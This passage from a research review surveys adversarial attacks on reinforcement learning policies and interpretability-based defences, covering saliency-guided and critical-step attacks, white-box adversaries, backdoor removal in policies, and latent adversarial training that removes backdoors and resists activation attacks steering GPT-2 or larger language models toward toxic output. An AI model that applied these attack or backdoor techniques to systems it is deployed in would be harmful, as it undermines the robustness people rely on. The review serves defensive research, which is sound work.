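| 0 | 0.02 | 0.08 |
| 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.02 |
| 0.5 | 0.31 | 0.01 |
| 0.75 | 0.23 | 0.01 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.08 |

Zongo and Wei attribute the difference to how far ahead each method plans. The margin h covers the next second, whereas the policy has learned sequences of speed changes that resolve a conflict over a longer time. Overriding single actions interrupts these sequences. With the largest weight on approach speed, the action filter performed worse than no filter. This result applies to a hand-designed margin and three possible actions, and filters trained together with the policy may do better. Unlike the observation filter, an action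 filter can also come with a proof that it maintains the margin under its assumptions, which a regulator might require.

The observation filter has a drawback similar to that of retraining. With accurate navigation, it raised near collisions from 0.02 to 0.08 per episode because the policy braked for dangers that did not exist. If navigation is always either perfect or degraded at R = 0.5, the filter reduces total near collisions only if navigation is degraded more than a sixth of the time. The filter may also slow traffic, which the study did not measure. Unlike retraining, a filter is easy to switch off or adjust when conditions change.

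Choosing R_max raises the same problem as choosing ε. With R_max at 0.1, the filter gave little protection once the true severity reached 0.25, and with R_max at 1, it caused more false alarms in good conditions. The filter also relies on accurate headings. An attacker who could falsify them might make a head-on approach look like a harmless crossing. Zongo and Wei expect the filter to complement adversarial training, with the filter making danger visible and the training improving the response to it, but they tested the filter only on a policy without such training.

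## Attempts to find and repair weaknesses from a policy's internals

Many of the attacks and defences described so far use a policy's weights, but hardly any require a developer to know what the network has learned. FGSM uses the gradient of the output with respect to the pixels, and RADIAL uses bounds on the output, but neither calculation shows whether a Pong policy relies on the ball or on the opponent's paddle. A few researchers have used explanations of a policy to look for its weaknesses, and fewer have used them to change its training.

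### Gradients and explanations

A gradient describes how the output reacts to small changes in one input. An explanation is a claim about what the network computes over many inputs, and a developer can use it to predict failures nobody has observed yet.

A linear policy has the same gradient at every input, and that gradient explains the whole policy. In the earlier example of braking and steering, it consists of the weights 2, −1 and 0.5. In a deep network, the gradient changes from one frame to the next, so an attacker can follow it successfully through a thousand frames without learning anything that applies to the next one.

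Most of the studies below provide more information about a policy than a gradient alone, but do not fully explain it. They try to establish which inputs or moments matter, what the activations represent, or which component fails. The results may guide the search for an attack, help diagnose a failure, or be used to retrain the policy.

### Which inputs matter

A saliency map gives each input number a score for its influence on the output. The simplest score is the absolute value of the gradient. Ranking the inputs by score helps an adversary that can alter only a few numbers, but it is of little use to one with a maximum-norm budget, which can change every number. In the braking example, where the preference for braking is 0.25, an adversary limited to one reading can flip the action by changing the first reading by 0.125, the second by 0.25 or the third by 0.5.

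*A Survey on Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Cheng, Yu and Xing, 2025) describes a 2020 attack by Jieyu Lin and colleagues on teams of cooperating agents. The adversary used saliency to guide its perturbations of one agent's observations, and the whole team's performance dropped significantly. The explanation was used only to search for perturbations. It was also a modest explanation, since a gradient-based saliency map is little more than a ranking of inputs by gradient. The STAR attack on legged robots learns a similar ranking by trial and error.

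Xing, Nagata and colleagues (2022), in *Policy Distillation with Selective Input Gradient Regularization for Efficient Interpretability*, put saliency into the training itself. Their aim was to get clear saliency maps quickly. Gradient maps of ordinary policies are noisy. A clearer map comes from blurring a small patch around each pixel and measuring how much the action probabilities change, but this took 0.97 seconds per frame in a driving simulator whose camera delivers a frame every 0.05 seconds. A gradient map took 0.002 seconds. Their method, DIGR, trains a policy whose gradient maps resemble the blur maps:

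1. Train an ordinary policy with PPO.
2. Record states from its episodes and compute a blur map for each, scaled so that the highest score is 1.
3. Start a new network with random weights.
4. Train the new network to reproduce the old policy's action probabilities, and penalize its gradient at every pixel that scores 0.1 or less in the blur map.

With Mₚ(i) for the old policy's blur score at pixel i, and M_g(i) for the new policy's gradient score, also scaled to a maximum of 1, the loss is

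(1/N) Σᵢ 1[ Mₚ(i) ≤ 0.1 ] · M_g(i) + α · KL( π_old ‖ π_new )

The bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. In a grid task, a red agent has to fetch a green object and ignore two other objects. In the original policy's gradient maps, the agent and the target had a total score of 56, and empty tiles had a total of 278. With DIGR, the totals were 73 and 0.

Without an attack, the new policies performed about as well as the originals. They were much more robust to FGSM, PGD, a version of FGSM with momentum, and MAD in both the grid task and the driving simulator. One possible reason is that the total saliency score over the agent, the target and the empty tiles fell from 334 to 73. If the largest gradient stayed the same, then by the linear argument for adversarial examples, a maximum-norm adversary could move the output only about a fifth as far by changing these pixels. This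 estimate is rough because the saliency maps are scaled, so they do not show whether the largest gradient grew.

Xing and colleagues found that copying the old policy without the gradient penalty helped only slightly, so the penalty accounts for most of the gain. They did not compare it with a penalty applied equally to all gradients, so the robustness may come from making the network less sensitive overall rather than from identifying which pixels matter. In that case, DIGR is close to the smoothness regularizer. All four attacks also follow gradients, so they can miss harmful observations within the budget when the network's gradients are uninformative. SA-RL, which doesn't use the policy's gradients, would have been a more demanding test.

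DIGR is nevertheless one of the few methods in which an explanation directly shapes the retrained network. The maps serve as training targets, so no person has to look at them.

### Which moments matter

A second group of methods looks for the time steps that decide an episode. Cheng and colleagues, who also worked on two of these methods, StateMask and RICE, describe how researchers have used them. EDGE, from 2021, records many episodes and fits a statistical model that relates the states to the final reward. StateMask, from 2023, trains a second network, called the mask, to find the steps at which the policy's choice makes no difference:

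1. At each step, the mask network receives the state and decides whether to "blind" the agent.
2. A blinded agent takes a random action. Otherwise it takes the action that its policy chooses.
3. Training adjusts the mask network so that blinding changes the final reward as little as possible. The network also needs an incentive to blind the agent, because never doing so would leave the reward unchanged.
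4. The steps at which the trained network does not blind the agent count as critical.

Neither procedure needs the policy's weights or activations. The explanation comes entirely from states, actions and rewards, and what it measures is close to a difference in value. If the agent is blinded at one step and there are n possible actions, the expected loss is

V(s) − (1/n) Σₐ Q(s, a)

An adversary that can trigger any action would instead look for steps with a large V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a). Suppose 17 of 18 actions lead to a return of 1000 and the other leads to 100, and the policy chooses one of the good ones. A random action then lowers the return by 50 on average, while the worst action lowers it by 900. StateMask could classify this step as unimportant even though an adversary should attack there. Ranking steps by how much random actions lower the return is better suited to finding where an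 agent needs to be careful in general.

To attack a policy, EDGE takes episodes that the policy won, finds the steps that contributed most to the victory and forces poor actions at those steps. Cheng and colleagues report that attacking only 10 percent of the time steps, chosen with StateMask, substantially reduced the reward, and that explanations with higher fidelity produced stronger attacks. The second result is not very surprising, because researchers measure fidelity with a test very similar to the attack, in which they disturb the agent at the steps marked as critical and record how much performance it loses.

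A more informative comparison would be with steps chosen at random or by a value function, and the survey gives no figures for either. How well random choice does depends on how many steps are decisive. Suppose a single wrong action at any of k steps loses the episode. An adversary that attacks each step with a probability of 10 percent then hits at least one of them with probability

1 − 0.9ᵏ

This is 10 percent for one decisive step, 41 percent for five and 88 percent for 20, so an explanation is most useful when very few steps matter. Value-based choice is a stronger baseline. In the Breakout tests described earlier, attacking only the frames chosen by Kos and Song's value-based method did about as much damage as applying FGSM to every frame.

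EDGE's developers also used it to repair policies. In You Shall Not Pass, they compared episodes that the runner lost to an adversarial blocker with episodes that it won, found the steps at which the blocker's behaviour misled the runner, and hid the blocker from the runner at only those steps. This raised the runner's win rate significantly. Gleave and colleagues' runner, which could never see the blocker, did much worse against a normal blocker. Hiding the blocker at only a few steps should reduce this problem.

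EDGE's other repair uses a table of corrective actions. At the critical steps of a lost episode, the developer tries random actions. If one turns the loss into a win, the program stores the state and the action in the table. During later use, the agent looks up each state and takes the stored action if it finds a match. The policy network does not change. The method needs enough random trials and a large enough table, and it would hardly ever find a match for a hopper, because the same 11 readings would rarely repeat exactly. xSRL, which Shefin and colleagues presented in 2024, also offers patches without retraining. It combines explanations of individual decisions with a summary of the policy's overall behaviour, and uses adversarial attacks to expose weak points.

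StateMask and a related method, AIRS, do use their results in retraining. They reset the simulator to the critical states and continue training from there. According to Cheng and colleagues, this easily leads to overfitting. The three-state example from earlier shows how a change of starting states can do harm. Under attack, a policy trained only from S2 should learn always to stay, which is worthless from S1. RICE, from 2024, therefore mixes the critical states with the ordinary ones. If C is the distribution of critical states, μ the usual starting distribution and β a number between 0 and 1, training episodes start from

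βC + (1 − β)μ

RICE also encourages the agent to explore during this training, so that it can move on from a merely adequate strategy. A 2025 method by Liu and Zhu identifies the agent's mistakes and uses explanations at two levels, one to adjust the reward function and the other to constrain the policy. Cheng and colleagues report that it outperformed earlier methods on MuJoCo tasks.

Both RICE and Liu and Zhu's method use the explanation in retraining, but they do so to raise ordinary return, and neither trains against an adversary. Starting more episodes just before a difficult landing, for example, may help a hopper recover from its own errors, but it doesn't expose the hopper to false sensor readings at that moment.

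SHINE, from 2024, uses both important moments and important inputs to remove a backdoor. A backdoor is a weakness that someone planted during training, which makes the policy misbehave when it sees a trigger, such as a pattern in the corner of the screen. SHINE first finds states in which the trigger is probably active, then isolates the input features that were decisive in all of them. It retrains the policy to ignore these features while preserving its performance without the trigger. Of the methods in the survey, SHINE goes most directly from diagnosis to repair. Its problem is easier, though, because a planted trigger leaves the same pattern in many states, while an ordinary adversary can compute a new perturbation for each state.

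A 2025 framework from MITRE, an American research organization, also ranks inputs and time steps by how much damage an attack on them does. Bissey and colleagues tested it on decision-making agents in a strategy game called CyberStrike. The framework is meant to find vulnerabilities before deployment, so the ranking is used to find and diagnose weaknesses in the agents rather than retrain them.

### What the activations represent

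A policy network's activations are the numbers its hidden units compute from an observation. Gleave and colleagues used them to study why the runner falls. They fitted a probability model to the activations from games against normal opponents, and found that activations from games against the adversary were very unlikely under this model. This difference could help detect an attack, but it does not identify the features that make the runner fall, and Gleave and colleagues did not use it in their retraining.

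Casper, Hadfield-Menell and Kreiman (2022), in *White-Box Adversarial Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, gave the activations directly to an adversary. Their test environment was a football simulation in which each agent controls a team of 11 players and chooses among 19 actions. The policies under attack had trained for 50 million steps, half of them against a scripted opponent and half against another trained agent. At each step, an adversary received the state of the game together with one of the following:

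- nothing else, as in an ordinary black-box attack;
- the policy's action probabilities and its estimate of V;
- the activations of the policy's last hidden layer;
- all of these numbers.

Each adversary trained with PPO for 50 million steps, and the experiment covered 20 policies. All three kinds of adversary with inside information learned faster than the black-box ones and performed better at the end of training, and the two that received activations did best. One-sided tests against the black-box adversaries gave p-values of 0.006 for the adversary that received action probabilities and value, and 0.00002 or less for the two that received activations.

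The policy computes its activations from the state, which the adversary already observes, so a black-box adversary with unlimited training could learn to respond just as well. An adversary given the activations does not have to learn how the policy processes the state. The activations are fed directly into another network without anyone interpreting them, so they are not an explanation in the usual sense.

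Another experiment in the paper supports this reading. Adversaries altered some of the internal activations of GPT-2-small, a language model, to make it produce toxic text. Those that received the model's activations were clearly ahead after 90,000 training steps, but black-box adversaries had caught up by 150,000.

Casper and colleagues also tested whether such adversaries make better training partners. They used robust adversarial reinforcement learning with three adversaries that altered the robot's torques. In the white-box version, the adversaries received the policy's activations and intended action. After training, the policies faced no adversary but 64 combinations of changed mass and friction. An earlier version of the paper, which trained the policies with SAC, gives these mean rewards:

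| Training | HalfCheetah | Hopper |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No adversary | 902 | 673 |
| Black-box adversaries | 914 | 645 |
| White-box adversaries | 1019 | 716 |

The white-box version outperformed the black-box version by about 11 percent on both robots. Of the four comparisons with the other methods, only the one with black-box adversaries on Hopper had a p-value below 0.05 (0.009).

A later version repeated the HalfCheetah experiment with PPO. Casper and colleagues trained 50 policies of each kind for 2.5 million steps and kept the better half. This time they found no sign of a difference between white-box adversaries, which use the policy's activations, and black-box ones, though policies trained with white-box adversaries still did better than those trained without any. The paper now lists the lack of a difference between the two kinds of adversary among its limitations.

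Both results are compatible with the idea that access to a policy's activations speeds up an adversary's learning. The football policy is a large network that processes images, whereas the HalfCheetah policy has only two small hidden layers. A black-box adversary may therefore learn to respond to the HalfCheetah policy quickly without seeing its activations. The tests with changed mass and friction do not show how either kind of policy would do under a worst-case attack.

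Hilton and colleagues came closer to a real explanation in *Understanding RL Vision* (2020), which studied a policy for CoinRun, a platform game with randomly generated levels. They grouped a hidden layer's activations by the objects that triggered them, such as enemies and saws, and traced how each group affected the action and the value estimate. This let them go through failed episodes step by step, including one in which an obstacle had been temporarily hidden from view. They also found moments when the network responded to an object that was not there, although these were too short to change the agent's behaviour.

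To check their analysis, Hilton and colleagues edited the network's weights by hand so that it would no longer detect one kind of hazard. If the analysis was correct, the edited agent would fail at that hazard and otherwise play normally, which it largely did. Few other studies of trained policies have tested an explanation by predicting the effect of an edit. But the edits created weaknesses that the original policy did not have. The study involved no adversary or retraining, and removing a network's ability to detect something is easier than adding a missing one.

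### Sensitive directions after adversarial training

Korkmaz (2024), in *Understanding and Diagnosing Deep Reinforcement Learning*, examined whether retraining removes a policy's weak points or moves them. The method looks for a pattern of pixel changes to which an Atari policy is sensitive across a whole episode. In each state sᵢ, let gᵢ be the gradient of a loss that rises as the preferred action becomes less likely. The method computes the matrix

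L = (1/n) Σᵢ gᵢ gᵢᵀ

and takes its eigenvector G with the largest eigenvalue. This is the direction, of length 1, with the largest average squared overlap with the gradients. Squaring is important because the gradients can point in opposite directions. Suppose an image has two pixels and three states have the gradients (3, 0), (−3, 0) and (0, 1). The average gradient is (0, 1/3), which misses the more sensitive pixel, while G is (1, 0). For a real game, G has one entry per pixel, so a developer can display it as an image.

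To compare two sets of states, Korkmaz computes G from the first set and G′ from the second and uses the ratio

Λ = (G′ᵀ L G′) / (Gᵀ L G)

where L belongs to the first set. The ratio is 1 if G′ captures the sensitivity in the first set as well as G does, and 0 if it captures none of it. The table compares an ordinary run with a second ordinary run, with a run under the Carlini–Wagner attack, which searches for a very small perturbation that changes the action, and with a run on slightly rotated images. The policies had trained with double DQN.

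| Game | Second ordinary run | Carlini–Wagner | Rotation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Freeway | 0.99 | 0.95 | 0.14 |
| BankHeist | 0.84 | 0.28 | 0.30 |
| RoadRunner | 0.77 | 0.16 | 0.34 |
| Pong | 0.49 | 0.04 | 0.14 |

The sensitive patterns under attacks and rotations thus differ from those in ordinary play. But the pattern also depends on which states the policy happens to visit, as the first column shows: in Pong, the patterns from two ordinary runs agree only by half.

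Korkmaz then applied the method to policies trained with the smoothness regularizer. These policies still had sensitive patterns, but in different parts of the screen and concentrated in small, separate areas. In RoadRunner and Freeway, the size of the gradient also varied much more from state to state than in ordinary policies. Korkmaz concludes that certified adversarial training still produces policies with non-robust features.

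Finding a policy's most sensitive direction does not prove that a perturbation within the budget can change its action, because any policy whose output depends on its input has such a direction. For example, Zhang and colleagues certified the actions of a regularized Pong policy, so a sensitive direction in that policy would be harmless for perturbations of one shade. The patterns are better evidence of where larger or different changes might do damage. They fit Korkmaz's earlier finding that a slightly brighter screen could make an adversarially trained policy collapse.

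Korkmaz suggests using the images to change the training environment, so that the policy learns to ignore the features they reveal. The paper does not test this, so the images remain a diagnostic tool. Developers could compute them after each round of retraining to find out where the policy's sensitivity has moved.

### Which component fails

Some agents consist of several parts, and an attack can aim at each. A world-model agent compresses the camera image into an internal state, predicts how this state will change and learns its behaviour partly from imagined episodes. In June 2026, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *ARB4WM*, presented a benchmark that attacks four such agents, all from the Dreamer family, on 20 simulated control tasks. The adversary always changes the image within a maximum-norm budget, using one gradient step or ten. Only the quantity it tries to increase differs:

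- policy divergence, the KL divergence between the action distributions with and without the attack;
- policy entropy, the randomness of the action;
- value suppression, the negative of the critic's estimate;
- latent drift, the squared distance between the internal state and its value without the attack;
- dynamics inconsistency, the KL divergence between the internal state inferred from the image and the one predicted from the past.

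The table shows results for R2-Dreamer, the most robust of the four agents. A score of 1 would mean full performance at every budget. MetaWorld has tasks for a robot arm, and the DeepMind Control Suite covers balancing, reaching and walking. The last column counts the combinations of agent and task, out of 80, in which each attack was the strongest.

| Attack | MetaWorld | DeepMind Control Suite | Strongest in |
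| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random noise | 0.87 | 0.82 | – |
| Policy divergence | 0.59 | 0.35 | 12 |
| Policy entropy | 0.47 | 0.38 | 28 |
| Value suppression | 0.50 | 0.35 | 32 |
| Latent drift | 0.60 | 0.39 | 4 |
| Dynamics inconsistency | 0.65 | 0.42 | 4 |

A tester who used only policy divergence, the counterpart of MAD for these agents, would have missed the strongest attack in 68 of 80 cases. Knowing the agent's structure therefore helps a tester search for perturbations.

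The results less clearly identify the component at fault. Zhang, Tan and colleagues attribute the success of value suppression to the critic's role in evaluating imagined episodes. But the critic does this only during training, and the attacks took place afterwards, with fixed weights. A trained Dreamer agent chooses its action from the internal state without using the critic. The perturbation must therefore affect the action through the internal state, which the policy and the critic share. This may also explain why the similar attack on PPO's value estimate, described earlier, was so weak. Those policies had a separate value network, so an observation that lowered the value estimate would not necessarily change the action.

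The benchmark also varies when the adversary attacks. On four tasks, R2-Dreamer's average score over all attacks, including random noise, was 0.58 when every frame was perturbed, 0.77 when every second frame was, and 0.94 when every fourth frame was. Attacking only the first half of the episode gave 0.75, and attacking only the second half gave 0.81. The paper presents the difference between the two halves as a sign that early errors persist in the agent's memory. That is plausible, but an agent without memory would show the same pattern if an early mistake left the robot in a bad position for the rest of the episode.

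Zhang, Tan and colleagues tested defences that compress the image, smooth it or add noise before it reaches the agent. Compression and smoothing recovered part of the lost performance, but much less once the adversary took the filter into account. These defences treat all five attacks alike and make no use of which one was strongest. A developer could add value suppression to the perturbations used in retraining, then test the agent on new attacks to see whether it had become more robust or had only learned to withstand value suppression.

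## Why interpretability is seldom part of the procedure

We can use surveys of interpretability and robustness research to check whether developers seldom use interpretability to make policies robust, before asking why.

### What the surveys contain

Schott and colleagues classify more than 50 attacks in their survey, which they have since revised to include papers from 2026. They sort the attacks by what the adversary alters, whether it targets the next action or the long-term return, how it computes the perturbation, and what access to the policy it needs. Their overview of adversarial training covers the choice of adversary, the element to perturb, the size and frequency of perturbations, and regularization. Neither scheme has a category for methods that start from an explanation of the policy.

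A few attacks come close to using interpretability, but they all run without anyone interpreting the result. The Jacobian saliency map attack computes how strongly each input affects each output, then changes the most influential inputs. SRIMA perturbs groups of inputs over several episodes, measures how far the return falls, and from then on attacks the group whose perturbation lowered it most. The survey also includes adversaries that Casper and colleagues gave access to a policy's activations.

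In their survey, Schott and colleagues list explainability as one of four directions for future work. They expect transparent decisions to make errors easier to detect and correct, but warn that more interpretable models may perform worse in complex environments.

Two papers from September 2026 divide the field similarly. Andam and colleagues sort robust training into methods that add a penalty to the loss and methods that train on attacked episodes, and they mention analyses of trained policies in a single clause. Li and colleagues review adversarial training, regularization and certification.

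A table in the survey of explainable reinforcement learning by Cheng and colleagues lists four papers that use explanations to launch attacks, seven that use them to refine policies and only two that use them to mitigate attacks. Those two are EDGE, which deals with a deceptive opponent, and SHINE, which deals with planted backdoors. Unlike ATLA, neither retrains a policy against an adversary that computes a new perturbation at every step.

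The claim therefore holds for these sources, but they are a small sample, and DIGR, which is missing from that table, is an exception. The surveys do not investigate why there are so few exceptions. Several documented facts could explain it, but it is an inference that any of them has kept developers from using interpretability.

### Competition from automatic search

A developer who wants to know how far a policy's return can fall can search for harmful perturbations directly. The learned adversary of Zhang and colleagues cut an ordinary hopper policy's return by four fifths, and training such an adversary takes only a few hours. Interpreting the policy is worthwhile for this purpose only if it helps the developer find perturbations that lower the return further, or that lower it by a similar amount with less effort.

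In the best-known case of an adversarial opponent, Gleave and colleagues first trained blockers that made a runner fall, using less than 3 percent as many time steps as the runner's own training. They examined the runner's activations only afterwards, and found that these were unusual and varied more from one time step to the next than in games against normal opponents. This helped to describe the failure, but retraining the runner required only the blocker.

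Insight can improve a search, as PA-AD shows by choosing the harmful action first. That idea applies to every policy, but an explanation applies to only one set of weights, and retraining keeps changing them. A run of 5 million steps in batches of 2048 contains about 2400 batches, too many for a person to check an explanation after each one, so only an automatic explanation could guide the whole run.

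The effectiveness of automatic search is well documented, but the search covers only the perturbation set that the developer has chosen, and even there a badly tuned adversary can miss the worst case. Its effectiveness explains why interpretability adds little to the search for small perturbations, but this explanation does not apply to other kinds of failure.

### Explanations that mislead

In *Exploratory Not Explanatory* (2020), Atrey, Clary and Jensen reviewed how researchers had used saliency maps to explain reinforcement learning agents, and found that the explanations were often subjective and impossible to refute. They then tested such explanations on Atari games by changing one element of a game and observing the effect on the map and the agent.

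In Breakout, saliency maps had highlighted the area around a gap in the wall of bricks, which suggested that the agent had learned to aim for gaps. If so, the highlighting should have followed the gap when Atrey and colleagues shifted and mirrored the bricks, but it did not do so consistently. In Amidar, the maps highlighted the displayed score. Changing the displayed number in different ways harmed the agent's play to different degrees, yet the maps looked much the same. Atrey and colleagues concluded that saliency maps are a source of hypotheses that still need testing, not explanations. They tested only three kinds of saliency map, so the result does not extend to methods such as the weight edits in CoinRun.

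A saliency map could harm retraining if it gives important pixels a low score. Suppose a car has two cameras and brakes if either one shows a pedestrian. Blurring the pedestrian in one image doesn't change what the car does, because the other image still triggers the brake. A map made by blurring one patch at a time therefore gives both pedestrian patches a score of zero. DIGR penalizes the new policy's gradient wherever the score is low, so here it would discourage the policy from using the pixels that matter most.

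Cheng and colleagues describe a check that can catch this error. The tester removes everything the explanation marks as unimportant and measures whether performance drops. In the example, the tester has to remove both pedestrians at once.

A wrong explanation does less harm in an attack than in retraining, because a failed attack soon shows up in the return. Retraining on a wrong explanation changes the policy itself, and the damage may go unnoticed until the policy needs both cameras.

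### Small networks and named readings

Another possible reason is that many benchmark policies contain few features that a person could name. A typical Hopper policy has only 4992 weights and 131 biases. Researchers who study image networks look for units that detect objects such as an enemy or a saw, but a Hopper policy has no such objects to detect.

The inputs to a locomotion policy already have names, such as torso height and knee angle. Schott and colleagues call such observations semantically meaningful, unlike raw pixels. Interpreting the policy requires explaining how the network combines these readings into torques, and people may have no words for the combinations it uses.

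The claim that the hidden units of such policies are hard to interpret is an inference, but Hilton and colleagues' CoinRun study gives it some indirect support. They proposed that interpretable features arise only if the training environment is varied enough. CoinRun generates a new level for each game, whereas Hopper always has the same robot on the same flat floor and may be too uniform for such features to arise.

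But a small network should also be easier to analyse. A developer can even avoid the problem by training a policy that people can read. Cheng and colleagues cite several methods that use decision trees or extract rules from a policy. The argument also does not cover Atari, where the screen shows many balls, paddles and enemies. This reason has the least support of those considered here.

### Policies that researchers have explained in detail

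Detailed accounts of what a trained policy computes exist for only a few networks, most of which solve puzzles. One moves a mouse through a maze to a piece of cheese. In training, the cheese was always in the top right part of the maze. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco et al., 2022) showed that a mouse trained this way often runs to the top right corner even when the cheese is elsewhere.

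Mini and colleagues then studied one of these networks in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network* (2023). They found 11 channels, or grids of activations, that track the position of the cheese. They could partly control where the mouse went by editing these activations, which is good evidence that the channels influence the policy's decisions. But the failure was already known when they began the analysis, as it was for Gleave and colleagues' runner.

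The other well-studied example is Sokoban, in which a player pushes boxes onto marked squares. Boxes cannot be pulled, so one wrong push can make a level unsolvable. *Planning in a recurrent neural network that plays Sokoban* (Taufeeque, Quirke and colleagues, 2024) found that a network's activations contain a plan that predicts its actions about 50 steps ahead. The plan also influences those actions, and it becomes longer and better over the first few steps of a level.

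Taufeeque and colleagues also found that the network sometimes moves in circles at the start of a level. This gives it more time to compute before it pushes, and they showed that training encourages this behavior. They used what they had learned to extend the network to puzzles much larger than those it was trained on.

This understanding took several research projects, including three papers on planning in Sokoban within about a year. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush et al., 2025) also studied planning in a Sokoban agent. *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (2025) added a mechanistic description of how a recurrent Sokoban network plans.

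The Sokoban results predict the network's behaviour, and the extension to larger puzzles shows that the predictions are useful. Predicting how the network fails under attack was not a goal of the work. But if the plan forms during the first few steps, a false observation then may do more harm than a later one. A tester could check this by comparing attacks on the early steps with the same number of attacks at random times.

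### Turning a finding into training

A gradient attack produces perturbed observations that retraining can use at once, whereas an explanation produces only a statement. For example, Delfosse and colleagues reported in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2024) that Pong agents can come to rely on the opponent's paddle. The paddle's height is a good substitute for the ball's because the game's built-in opponent follows the ball. Their own agents act on a list of named concepts, so the researchers were able to remove the opponent from the list.

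An ordinary network that receives pixels has no such list. A developer with the same suspicion about an ordinary Pong policy could proceed as follows:

1. Turn the suspicion into a prediction that could prove false. Here it is that moving the opponent's paddle, with everything else unchanged, often changes the action.
2. Test the prediction by moving the paddle in recorded frames and counting how often the action changes. As a control, move something irrelevant of similar size, such as part of the score display.
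3. If the prediction holds, define a perturbation set P(s). It could contain all versions of the frames in which the paddle is up to 10 pixels higher or lower, which gives 21 versions including the original.
4. Check that the best action is the same for all versions. Otherwise, retraining would teach the policy to ignore useful information.
5. Add a penalty to the training loss:

   κ Σₛ max over ŝ in P(s) of KL( π(· | s) ‖ π(· | ŝ) )

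6. Retrain the policy, repeat the test from step 2 on new frames, measure the clean return and train new adversaries against the result.

The penalty in step 5 has the same form as the smoothness regularizer but uses a different perturbation set. With 21 versions, the program can try them all, so it doesn't need a gradient search or computed bounds. The developer could change the training data instead of the loss, by making the opponent move at random so that its paddle no longer reveals where the ball is.

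Ordinary adversarial training would not cover this weakness, because moving a bright paddle on a dark background changes some pixels by far more than the usual limit of 1/255. But with ordinary adversarial training the developer has to choose only one number, ε, while steps 1, 3 and 4 require judgement about the game and have to be repeated for each finding.

This difficulty is the best documented of the possible reasons. Cheng and colleagues criticize a 2022 method in which people point out what an agent should have done and the agent retrains on their corrections. They object that people have to find the critical steps and write the rules, and that the retraining is improvised and slow. They also call for explanations that developers can act on and that fit into the process of refining a policy.

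Researchers have automated parts of the conversion. ICoPro, from 2024, also starts from human corrections but uses a margin loss, which typically raises the Q-value of the corrected action until it exceeds the others by a set amount. It also uses the network's own predictions as extra labels, so people can provide fewer. SHINE needs no human corrections, but it only handles planted backdoors. A method for ordinary weaknesses would also need a way to identify the features the policy should ignore, which vary by task.

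### What explanations could add

The case for interpretability is strongest when a failure lies outside the perturbations an adversary can search. An adversary that can only change brightness by one shade will never move a paddle, however well it is tuned. In the Pong example, the finding about the paddle identifies a perturbation set that the developer might not have considered. Researchers have also found failures outside the usual budget without using explanations, by rotating images or training new opponents. Explanations are therefore one of several sources of candidate perturbations, but they can point to a cause that a list of standard image changes would miss.

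Interpretability might show whether retraining removed a weakness or hid it. If none of 1000 attacked episodes fails after retraining, the failure rate under that attack is below about 0.3 percent, with 95 percent confidence. This bound does not cover other attacks, and retrained Go programs have lost to new ones.

A developer could also test the retrained Pong policy by running it on an original frame and replacing the activations of a few units with those from a frame in which the paddle has moved. If this changes the action, some units still respond to the paddle and others normally cancel the effect. The cancellation may fail when the paddle moves farther than it did in training. If the network no longer responded to the paddle at all, replacing the activations would not change the action.

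Existing studies have compared policies before and after adversarial training but have not used the results in another round. *Investigating Vulnerabilities of Deep Neural Policies* (Korkmaz, 2021) compared adversarially trained policies with ordinary ones by the Fourier spectrum of the smallest successful perturbations, which separates fine detail from broad changes in brightness, and by how sensitive each policy is to individual features. Korkmaz presented the work as an initial step towards understanding what adversarial training does to a policy. The studies described here have not tested whether such a diagnosis leads to better retraining than simply adding more adversaries.

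### Perturbing activations instead of inputs

Latent adversarial training works on a network's internals without requiring anyone to interpret them. The adversary changes the activations of a hidden layer, and training teaches the later layers to give the right output anyway. *Reliably fast adversarial training via latent adversarial perturbation* (2021) describes a version for classifiers. If h is the vector of activations in a layer and L is the loss, the perturbed activations are

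h′ = h + η · sign(∇L)

where the gradient is with respect to h and η limits the size of the change. This is the fast gradient sign method applied inside the network, and it can act on several layers at once. To a first approximation, it raises the loss by η times the sum of the absolute values of the gradient. Training against it therefore makes the loss less sensitive to the activations, much as the smoothness regularizer makes the output less sensitive to the input.

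Latent adversarial training is appealing because the developer does not have to know which input would cause a failure. If an unforeseen input would push the activations in a harmful direction, the adversary may find that direction without finding the input. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (Casper, Schulze et al., 2024) tested the method on image classification, text classification and text generation. The method usually gave both better robustness to new attacks and better performance on unperturbed data than adversarial training on inputs.

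Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues applied a targeted version of latent adversarial training to large language models in *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs* (2024). Their adversary changes the model's activations to cause a specific harmful behaviour. Training against it made the models harder to manipulate into giving harmful answers and helped remove backdoors without knowledge of the trigger.

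Neither survey describes latent adversarial training of a control policy, although someone may have tried it. Schott and colleagues distinguish attacks on the observation, the action, the transition, and the state before or after the transition, but have no category for attacks on the policy's activations. The nearest method in their survey, DRAGEN, searches the latent space of a model that generates training environments, so it perturbs those environments rather than the policy's activations.

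Transferring the method to a robot would raise a problem that interval bounds also have. In the earlier example of two identical hidden units that always cancel, an adversary that can change each activation by 0.1 can move the output to 0.2, which no observation could do. Training would then protect the policy against an output that can't occur, perhaps lowering its clean return. The same freedom would also let the adversary imitate observations far outside the usual budget, such as a crosswalk from which the pedestrians have vanished. A developer would need to test which effect is larger, and could start with the small Hopper networks, for which strong attacks and published returns already exist.
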